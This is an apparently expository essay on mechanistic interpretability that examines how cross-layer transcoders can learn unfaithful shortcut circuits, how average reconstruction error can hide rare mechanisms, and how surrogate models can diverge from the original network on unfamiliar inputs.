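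A perfect match to the original network's Jacobian may not be desirable. If the original spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian will contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that are side effects of the sharing. A readable surrogate should leave out those nine, so it is hard to say how close a match is close enough.

Jacobian matching can push a surrogate towards the right function around its training data, but it can't distinguish between two ways of computing that function. For the absolute value function, the one-feature skip transcoder $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$ computes the same function as the original's two neurons, so their Jacobians are identical wherever the derivative exists. Olah's results are also confined to this toy problem. In transcoders for real models, trained without the Jacobian penalty, Shabalin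 and Piotrowski found that Jacobian agreement in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than for sparsified neurons.

### Why features write to later layers

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in more ways because it lets one feature serve several layers, which is also what makes it useful. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for allowing this.

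Neighbouring layers can compute a feature jointly. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so two layers can work almost side by side, like the halves of one larger layer. Anthropic's researchers call this *cross-layer superposition*. Features can also persist across layers. Once a network represents a text as being about Denmark, that information can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and it will appear again in each layer's separate dictionary. In a hypothetical example from the 2024 note, two features combine to form a third. Describing this takes 13 features with separate SAEs, but only three with an ideal crosscoder.

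CLTs do have measurable advantages over PLTs. For one prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. On another prompt, the share of influence that travelled from input to output entirely through features, rather than through the transcoders' errors, was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that this share was generally higher with CLTs than with PLTs in GPT-2, though not dramatically, even when both had about the same number of parameters.

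The 2024 note warned that the resulting causal story "likely differs" from the model's own, and Anthropic's later work gave an example. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLTs produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaced with features in layer 1. This simplification is welcome if the seven features merely pass along and amplify the same information. But in the PLT graph, they also activate a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that the original network has the same interaction.

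### How two steps become one

The original's mechanism is uncertain in the Copenhagen case, so Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is $1$ for true or $-1$ for false. The first layer has four neurons,

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

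and the second has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, then $e = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The sum $e+f+g+h$ therefore counts how many of the two XORs are true, and $i$ is 1 only if both are. Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a CLT and a pair of PLTs on all 16 inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. The PLT for the second layer learned to read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in the second layer and relied entirely on eight features in the first. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and corrected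 the outputs.

A first-layer feature can do this because a single threshold is enough to detect one specific input. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 if $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. On that input, the original has three active neurons ($e$, $g$ and $i$), but a single CLT feature can write all three values.

This CLT passes Olah's test of matching the true state after every step, but it is wrong about where the second state comes from. If we run the original on that same input and overwrite $e$ with 0 before the second layer, the final answer drops to 0, because $i$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(0+1-1)$. The CLT predicts no change, since its account of the second layer doesn't use $e$.

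PLTs can also make this mistake, because the residual stream still contains $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ when the second layer reads it. Four second-layer features like the one above could compute $i$ from the raw inputs, and at most one of them would be active on any input, just like the single correct feature. The PLT in the experiment found the correct solution, but the sparsity penalty did not favor it.

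Some readers of the study were unconvinced that the CLT's shortcut matters. One said that a wrong circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than $1$ and $-1$. Lange and colleagues thought the test was worth running but replied that two circuits can agree on unfamiliar inputs too and still differ. Their toy network can be used to prove the point. If we add up the four features

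$$\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big),$$

one for each choice of signs, the total equals $i$ for *every* set of inputs between $-1$ and 1, including all the fractions. The trained CLT need not have found this version of the shortcut, but a CLT that did would pass the suggested test and still fail when someone overwrites $e$.

Such a CLT would be good enough for predicting outputs, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what disabling part of the first layer would do, or whether the network computes intermediate results.

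### The price of writing to another layer

Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the CLT's sparsity penalty, which treats everything a feature writes as one long vector and charges for its length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the long vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}.$$

If $N$ separate features each write to one layer, their total length is $N$. For nine layers, one feature that writes to all of them has length 3, while nine separate features have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty increases this ratio. If $c$ times the activation is 1, the single feature's penalty is $\tanh(3) \approx 1$, and the nine separate features' total penalty is $9\tanh(1) \approx 6.9$. A CLT that uses TopK counts only active features, so it doesn't penalize a feature for writing to more layers.

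This lower penalty makes a CLT merge seven Copenhagen features into one, as intended. The 2024 crosscoder note discusses both ways of computing the penalty. Its experiments summed the separate lengths for each layer, which makes layer-specific features easier to find, but it reports that the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features.

A larger problem doesn't necessarily make a shortcut impractical, because the penalty applies only to active features. With ten XORs instead of two, the two-step network needs 21 neurons, and a one-step version needs 1,024 features to cover every input for which the answer is true. Only one of those features would be active at a time. The size of the dictionary does limit how large a shortcut can be, but CLTs for real models have up to tens of millions of features. Lange and colleagues concede that such lookup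 tables may still be infeasible for many real computations, since 30 XORs would need about a billion features.

### Signs of the same shift in language models

If CLTs in general take such shortcuts, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. They trained the PLTs jointly to keep the comparison fair. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features in every layer, while the CLT often had more than three times as many in the first layer as in later ones.

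They also looked at Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using existing transcoders. For several dozen prompts, they added up how much the features in each layer contributed to the model's top prediction. The total grew steadily from layer to layer with the PLTs, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT. This comparison is less controlled than the first because different groups trained the CLT and the PLTs.

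*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more mixed pattern in a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Its CLTs activate exactly 360 features per token, in any distribution over the layers, so an even split would give each layer 10. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4 on average. Between layers 5 and 27, features went mainly to the layers that are hardest to reconstruct. The pattern at the two ends looks more like the one Lange and colleagues describe. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. A JumpReLU CLT for the same model ranged from 1.35 to 28.5 features per layer and also peaked at layer 16.

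So the pile-up in the first layer isn't universal, but the last layers emptied in both models. Neither finding shows that the CLTs skip steps, because a feature that the original model computes early and then keeps would also be assigned to an early layer. CLTs are designed to handle such features efficiently. Lange and colleagues accept that a persisting feature and a shortcut can look identical in the CLT.

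Standard scores don't show whether the early features replaced redundant copies or real intermediate steps either. The flexible CLT reconstructed the last nine layers worse than a CLT that had to use 10 features in every layer. But its average FVU was lower (27.1% against 27.6%) and more of the influence in its graphs passed through features (0.62 against 0.58), so it is the better surrogate by the usual standards. Those scores would improve in the same way in either case.

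### Two accounts of the MIT licence

In practice, two reasonable surrogates can support opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Lange and colleagues give an example from the MIT licence, a short legal text attached to a lot of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. This prediction could come from memorisation of the licence or from general knowledge of grammar and law.

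The PLT graph suggests mostly the latter. One group of late-layer features promotes forms of the word "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they single out "sell". Some direct connections from the words of the licence may add a memorised correction.

The CLT graph also has a feature for saying "sell", and one that fires on the commas in this particular list of verbs. But both connect mainly to features in the first two layers that detect individual tokens or fire on almost everything. The graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features. Judging by this graph alone, the model has memorized the licence.

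Some independent evidence supports the present-tense features. They fired where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and did not fire in any of 20 control prompts. Moderately suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented licence also turned present-tense verbs into forms like "publishing".

I find this fairly persuasive evidence that Gemma has a general mechanism for verb forms and that the CLT missed it, but less persuasive on the larger question.

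Changing "sell" to "selling" affects the form of the verb, but the model could still have chosen that verb by reciting the licence. Lange and colleagues say that without a known answer, the CLT might be right and the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the PLTs. Olah's toy problem gives a reason to distrust either surrogate here, because the MIT licence is the kind of text that recurs in training data.

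One reader also objected that the case could be described more modestly as a CLT missing one middle-layer feature. The researchers replied that the penalty makes such omissions likely, which was their point, and that they were working on further cases. With only one case, the objection is still partly justified.

A better test, proposed by Lange and colleagues, would block what the later layer receives from the earlier one for the feature in question, while leaving both layers' other work alone. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely reinforce the same feature, and break if the later layer turns the earlier result into something new. In the Boolean network, removing $e$ through $h$ from the second layer's input breaks it. The test is harder to run in a language model, because someone must first find the direction that carries the intermediate result, and the CLT may have no feature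 that points to it.

### Changing what the CLT pays for

Lange and colleagues considered separate decoder penalties the most promising remedy, though they hadn't tried them. These penalties add up the length of what a feature writes to each layer, as the 2024 crosscoders did, so the total penalty for writing to nine layers is 9 whether one feature does it or nine do. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that when one dictionary covers two models, adding the lengths separately similarly encourages features that belong to only one of them.

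Penalizing the writes to each layer separately removes the joint penalty's bias toward shortcuts, but it doesn't reward the correct mechanism. If one feature writes to two layers, the joint penalty is 1.41 and the separate penalty is 2. Two single-layer features also have a total penalty of 2, so the separate penalty wouldn't favor either version.

In the only reported trial, which Hansen described in a comment on the study, using the summed lengths to train CLTs for Qwen 3 models made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. It also made the penalty harder to tune. A likely reason for the small difference is that the sum was still inside the tanh. With the numbers used above, a feature that writes to nine layers gets a joint penalty of $\tanh(3) = 0.995$ and a summed penalty of $\tanh(9) = 1.000$, which are practically the same. Applying the tanh to each layer's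 length before summing would penalize every layer, but Hansen didn't report trying that.

Another approach is to limit how far a feature can write, for instance to its own layer and the next four. In an 80-layer model, this would also cut the number of layer-to-layer connections from 3,240 to about 390, so training would take much less compute. It would prevent a feature in layer 1 from writing the answer in layer 40, but a two-step computation in neighbouring layers, like the Boolean network's, would still fit inside the window. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tried different window widths on their crosscoders and found that the loss changed steadily with width, with no narrow window giving most of the benefit. They measured error and sparsity, so whether a window makes the surrogate more faithful remains open.

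One could also penalise uneven activity across layers directly. But in the Qwen results some layers really are much harder to reconstruct than others, so forcing an even split could create features with no counterpart in the original network. Another untested suggestion from Lange and colleagues is to reward features whose activations track those of real neurons in the same layer. That would keep the surrogate closer to the original, but it would work less well where single neurons are hard to interpret, and that difficulty is the main reason for using a surrogate.

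In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each of the original network's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the matrix, instead of fitting a second network. They train the split so that only a few pieces matter on any one input and the output stays about the same when the others are partly or wholly removed, even in the combinations that an adversarial search finds most damaging. Because every piece belongs to a particular weight matrix, the split can't move a later layer's computation into an earlier layer, as the Boolean CLT did. On their test model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, the method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders and showed less feature splitting. It remains to be seen whether the method works on networks as large as those researchers now study with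 CLTs.

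## Read the residual error

No surrogate reproduces everything, and the part it misses, called the *residual error*, may contain an important mechanism. Researchers measure this error at the layer being imitated, in the network's predictions after they swap in the surrogate, and in graphs that trace how the network made a single prediction. These measures are all averages or totals, so a surrogate can miss a mechanism without changing any of them much.

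### Error at each layer

The usual measure of error at a layer is FVU. The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained had errors of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active on average, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer CLTs aren't obviously better. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, reports explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which is an FVU of 0.2 to 0.3. The flexible Qwen CLT from November 2026 had an average FVU of 0.27. We can't use these numbers to rank the methods because the models differ, but an error of a fifth or more is still normal.

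Averaging the error over layers can hide a layer that the surrogate barely reproduces. If 17 layers have an FVU of 0.05 and one has 0.95, the average is 0.1. A researcher making a claim about that last layer needs the layer's own FVU.

A low FVU also needn't mean that the features predict behaviour well. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs trained at the same place in Gemma 3 1B and measured how well the features' effects, when combined, account for the model's behaviour on three simple tasks. FVU had almost no correlation with two measures of misprediction (between $-0.11$ and $0.03$).

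### How much a rare mechanism adds

The larger problem with averages is that rare events hardly affect them. Suppose a feature is active on a share $r$ of tokens and adds a vector of squared length $E$ to the target when it is active. If the surrogate lacks this feature and gets everything else right, then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{rE}{V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the target. Say the feature is active on one token in 100,000, or about once in a novel, and has typical energy, meaning that $E = V$. Leaving it out adds 0.00001 to the FVU. An FVU of 0.1 therefore has room for 10,000 such features, provided that their contributions don't overlap.

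Setting $E = V$ underestimates how many features could be missing, because it lets one feature carry as much as a whole typical activation. If 88 features share the variance equally, each has $E = V/88$, and 880,000 features could be missing at an FVU of 0.1. At an FVU of 0.01, 88,000 could still be missing.

Measures based on predictions have the same weakness. If the missing feature causes a large KL divergence, say 5, on the tokens where it matters, the average KL divergence rises by only 0.00005. A test on a million tokens would include about ten of those tokens, and the failure would be obvious to someone who knew which ten to check. It therefore helps to report the error separately for the inputs that a claim is about, although this can't reveal a mechanism nobody has thought of.

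Training only weakly favors learning such features, because they reduce the loss so little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all from the most common ones, and the best, TopK, found 43%. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE that learns only those well can still explain a good share of the variance.

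More training may not help either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which an SAE can settle into a stable solution with a feature missing. This can happen when the missing feature varies widely while the features in the dictionary are inactive.

### Error in the predictions

Swapping the surrogate into the network shows whether the error affects the output. The 18-layer replacement model agrees with the original on the most likely next token 50% of the time, but the test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The figure therefore isn't comparable with agreement rates on ordinary text, and it doesn't measure whether the replacement model reproduces the original's mistakes, which researchers often want to explain.

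Top-token agreement is also a crude measure. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the surrogate swaps them, the top token changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the original gives one token 0.99 and two others 0.005 each, and the surrogate gives the same tokens 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the top token stays the same but the KL divergence is about 0.86.

Many papers instead report cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They often convert it into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0% means doing no better than deleting the layer's activations. This can make a poor surrogate look good. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original, 2.5 with the surrogate and 12 with the activations deleted. The surrogate then recovers $(12-2.5)/(12-2) = 95\%$ of the loss. But it raises the model's uncertainty from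 the equivalent of about 7 equally likely tokens to about 12.

Cross-entropy can improve even when the surrogate leaves something out. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the SAE's reconstructions predicted text better than the real activations did. *ScopeSAE* attributes the gain to the removal of a part of the activations that lies outside the directions most relevant to prediction. This omission is a defect in an explanation of the original network, which does have that part and may make some of its errors because of it. KL divergence is the safer measure because it counts any departure from the original's predictions, including improvements.

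Replacing several layers at once compounds their errors, which can reverse a ranking of surrogates based on explained variance. The SAEs in *ReSAE* (2026) explained less variance than standard SAEs but preserved cross-entropy better when they replaced several layers of Pythia-1.4B together.

### The local replacement model matches by construction

A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time is a shaky basis for explaining a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues explain single prompts with the local replacement model, which adds the missing part back. If $x_0$ is the input to some MLP on the chosen prompt, the local model computes

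$$\text{TC}(x) + e, \qquad e = \text{MLP}(x_0) - \text{TC}(x_0).$$

At $x = x_0$, the transcoder terms cancel and leave the MLP's exact output. A transcoder that always outputs zero has $e = \text{MLP}(x_0)$, so a local replacement model built from such transcoders would match all of the original model's predictions on the prompt without explaining any of them.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the correction $e$ is a fixed vector, so the match holds only for the prompt that supplied it. Suppose a layer computes $x^2$ and its transcoder computes $3x$. At $x_0 = 2$ the layer gives 4 and the transcoder gives 6, so $e = -2$ and the local model $3x + e$ matches the layer. At $x = 3$ the layer gives 9, but the local model gives 7.

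The local model supports an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the prompt's tokens and the active features combine to produce a prediction. Each correction appears in the graph as an *error node*. Error nodes have outputs but no inputs, so a researcher who traces a prediction backwards has to stop there. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses the same construction for an image generator. Its pruning method drops features to make the graph readable but keeps every error node, which is good practice because the unexplained part stays visible.

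### Scoring a graph by its error nodes

Two scores summarise how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. *Completeness* is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the prediction. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the prediction entirely through features.

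On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while their PLTs had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. Why do the replacement scores differ so much when the completeness scores are almost equal?

In a hypothetical chain from a prompt token through two features to the prediction, 80% of the input at each of the three links comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3 = 0.51$. With six links, completeness would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would be 0.26 because longer paths have more places for error to enter.

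The CLT's graphs have shorter paths. On the prompt about capitals, they averaged 2.3 links, compared with 3.7 for the PLTs. Using those lengths as a rough guide, $0.80^{2.3}$ is 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is 0.40, close to the real replacement scores. So path length could explain most of the CLT's advantage, whether its paths are short because it merges redundant features or because it skips real steps.

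The scores are hard to compare across studies. *CLT-Forge* reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8. Both are well above the 18-layer CLT's, but its reconstruction error is also larger. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose with the length of a conversation but does not explain why. A comparison therefore needs the same model and prompts.

Even a perfect score would not account for whatever the method holds fixed. The local replacement model freezes attention patterns, so its graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question asking when the Second World War ended. In the graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct answer. The model works out that 1945 is correct largely through its attention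 patterns, so the graph omits this step, and no error node shows that it is missing.

Published diagrams are also much smaller than the graphs behind them. For one prompt about an acronym, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues left out still more in the paper's simplified diagrams, which they chose not to score. A reader should ask for the score of the graph that the explanation uses.

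In the worst case, error nodes leave a behavior unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The average error on ordinary text would not have predicted this.

### Random and structured error

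Two surrogates can have the same FVU and very different errors. For example, an activation might have 768 dimensions and an error whose squared length is 0.1 of the variance. If the error points in a random direction, a later layer that reads one direction receives on average $0.1/768$ of the variance, or about 0.00013. If the error always lies along that direction, the layer receives all 0.1. Random errors also tend to cancel over many tokens, while a missing feature causes the same mistake each time.

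Early evidence suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changed the predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the KL divergence was roughly 2 to 4.5 times as large.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the comparison with uniformly random directions was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 is more sensitive to those directions. A uniformly random step therefore lies mostly in directions to which the network hardly responds. Lee and Heimersheim instead stepped along the difference between two artificial activations, generated to vary in the same way as real ones. These steps affected the predictions about as much as the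 SAE's errors did, especially in layer 6, although the result varied by layer.

The errors are therefore no worse than other realistic changes of the same size. This is only partly reassuring, because the errors still fall in directions that the network uses, and we can't tell from their average effect whether a particular feature is among those directions.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAE errors contain by testing whether a linear map could predict them from the original activations. If an SAE has no feature for French text, for example, the French direction is still present in the activation, so a linear map can read it and predict that part of the error. Missing features should therefore make the error linearly predictable.

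For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear map could predict about half of the error vector (from 15% to 72%). The error's size was even easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most cases. Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The error therefore doesn't look like random noise, and shrinkage doesn't explain these patterns either.

The other half, the nonlinear part, is harder to interpret. As the SAEs grew, its size in the middle layers stayed about the same, provided that the number of active features was fixed. A slower and more accurate encoder lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part nearly unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains fewer features left to learn than the other part. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part had a higher FVU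 (0.59 against 0.54) and somewhat less readable features, but these differences are too small to confirm the suspicion. The nonlinear part does affect the network's performance, since each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

Some of the residual, which researchers often call "dark matter", is probably there only because the dictionary has too little room. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone and compared them with general-purpose ones. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. The general-purpose SAEs had apparently left out linear features that a dictionary could have held.

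### When a circuit depends on the error

These studies describe residuals in general, but an AI Safety Camp project, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, examined one behaviour of Gemma 2 2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose "go" over "goes", making the verb agree with "girls" rather than "assistants". In a circuit made of SAE features and error nodes, the team replaced the error nodes at the last word with their average values in all but the last two layers. The score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with everything averaged.

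They then repeated the experiment while restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 to their normal values. This recovered most of the performance, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.85. One of the features represents a plural subject. This suggests that earlier layers build up this information in a form that the SAEs fail to capture, and that it appears as features only in the later layers. A diagram of the features alone would show the plural subject appearing in layer 18 with almost no source in earlier layers.

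The errors might instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or redundant older versions of the features they found. A commenter offered another explanation, that removing the errors breaks later layers by giving them an unnatural input. The team replied that the errors carry information about the particular sentence, because copying them from a sentence with the other kind of subject pushes the model towards the other verb. This reply is fairly convincing, and the commenter agreed that it weakened the objection, though both effects could be at work. The results are preliminary and cover one grammatical task, and the team kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, a third of the total.

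Residuals can also contain information that matters for safety. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Google DeepMind) reports that linear classifiers for detecting harmful requests did significantly worse on new kinds of jailbreak when trained on SAE reconstructions than when trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had lost some information useful for recognising harmful requests.

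*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trains a second SAE on whatever the main dictionary fails to reconstruct. This gives a list of candidate features rather than a single FVU figure, and each feature must then be labeled and tested. The method is sensible when the error is large, but the second SAE's training also favors learning common features first, so both SAEs may miss a mechanism that occurs only once in a novel-length text.

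### What follows from a large or a small error

A large error mainly weakens claims about absence and completeness. If a fifth of the variance is missing, a researcher can't infer that a network has no deception feature from the surrogate's lack of one, or assume that a graph shows every route to an answer. The error weakens claims about mechanisms the surrogate did find less. If intervening on a feature's direction in the original network changes the answer as predicted, that result is valid even if the surrogate missed other things. Ameisen and colleagues found mechanisms that held up under such interventions, despite the error nodes in their graphs.

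A small average error limits the number of large errors but doesn't rule them out. If the FVU is 0.01, at most 1% of tokens can have a squared error as large as the target's variance, because more than that would push the FVU above 0.01. In a million tokens, that still allows 10,000 errors that large, and they could all be on the same topic. This limit applies only to text from the distribution used to measure the error.

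Low error also doesn't show that a surrogate has the original's mechanism. The skip transcoder for the absolute value function had zero error but lacked one of the original's two neurons. In the Sparse Transformer, a test case for these methods, error was low but the mechanism was only partly recovered. Reducing the FVU from 0.2 to 0.01 gives a much better imitation of the layer on familiar text, but it doesn't show what that imitation does on anything else.

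## Test the surrogate on inputs it was not fitted to

If a surrogate and the original give different outputs for the same new input, they are different functions, and the surrogate's account is wrong in some respect. If they agree, they may still compute the answer differently. The one-feature skip transcoder for the absolute value did so while matching the original on every possible input. Agreement on new inputs is therefore only modest evidence for the surrogate's account.

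A surrogate that disagrees with the network on new inputs may still have the right mechanism with slightly wrong numbers. Suppose a layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and its surrogate computes $0.9\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$. For $x$ between 0 and 2 the error is at most 0.1, but at $x = 101$ it is 10. The surrogate still responds to the same input as the layer and starts responding at the same point, and changing 0.9 to 1 removes the error.

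### A shortcut that fails outside the training range

The Boolean network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps shows what a wrong mechanism looks like. If we write $s = a-b$ and $t = c-d$, its output is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(|s|-1) + \text{ReLU}(|t|-1) - 1\big).$$

The earlier one-step shortcut, the sum of $\text{ReLU}(\pm s \pm t - 3)$ over the four sign choices, matches this for all inputs between $-1$ and 1, including the 16 binary ones. It is a hand-built illustration, not the CLT that Lange and colleagues trained.

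Now take $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, so that $s = 3$ and $t = 0$. The original gives $\text{ReLU}(2 + 0 - 1) = 1$. In the surrogate, two features receive $3 - 3 = 0$ and the other two receive $-6$, so the output is 0.

Not every input outside the range exposes the difference. The table shows what happens if we multiply all four binary inputs by the same factor. (If neither XOR is true, both models always give 0.)

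| Factor | One XOR true: original | One XOR true: surrogate | Both true: original | Both true: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The surrogate matches the original network on all 16 inputs when they are doubled, but disagrees on eight when they are multiplied by 1.5. A researcher who tried only doubling might conclude that the surrogate extrapolates well. It therefore helps to write down a rival mechanism before choosing test inputs, and to work out where its outputs would differ from the surrogate's.

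We can check whether the surrogate is only badly calibrated by keeping its four features and changing their threshold and strength. Matching the binary inputs and the input with $s = 3$ requires a threshold of 2 and a strength of one half. This corrects every row in which one XOR is true. But when both are true and the factor is 1.5, the surrogate now gives $\tfrac12(6-2) = 2$ instead of 3. No common threshold and strength fits all the rows, so the features themselves are wrong.

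At a factor of 1.5, the original network outputs 1 even though only one XOR is true. The surrogate outputs 0, which is a better answer to the Boolean question but wrongly predicts the original's output.

### Simplified models that generalise differently

The same thing happens in trained transformers. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing that token's "key" vector with the current token's "query" vector. The researchers simplified the second layer's keys and queries, either by keeping only the directions in which they vary most or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training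 strings.

A simplified model with four directions reproduced nearly all of the original network's predictions on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

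Friedman and colleagues suggest that the directions with the most variance encode coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These features are usually enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings, but unfamiliar strings require finer distinctions that account for less of the variance. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap, though a method that keeps the highest-variance directions could still drop a low-variance one that matters.

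A third simplification made the head read only the earlier token with the highest score. It needed no fitting, and it agreed well with the original on everything except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher relying on it would therefore have overestimated how well the original generalises. Because this simplification had passed the tests on new bracket patterns, its failure on deeper strings shows that a surrogate can pass one kind of new-input test and fail another.

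The researchers then trained larger models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was lower in the new languages, especially for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Agreement was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

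These models are small, and the simplifications are cruder than an SAE or a transcoder. The experiments show that a surrogate can be faithful on familiar data and mislead in either direction on other data, but they don't measure how often transcoders do this. The researchers simplified one component at a time, so replacing a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

### Testing circuits by their outputs

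Researchers can run the same kind of test on circuits. A 2026 experiment used a tiny XOR network in which several circuits gave all four correct answers. The experimenters tested these circuits on noisy inputs and, separately, on stretched inputs, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). When the full network had trained on noisy inputs, neither test clearly separated the two best circuits. When it had trained only on the four exact inputs, one circuit did better with noise and another with stretching. Training on those four points had left the network's behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained.

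A circuit can also match the full model well on average but fail on some inputs from the task for which it was found. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches for the inputs on which a published circuit's predictions have the highest KL divergence from the full model's. The circuits for the task with John and Mary and for completing Python documentation both failed to match the full model on some ordinary inputs.

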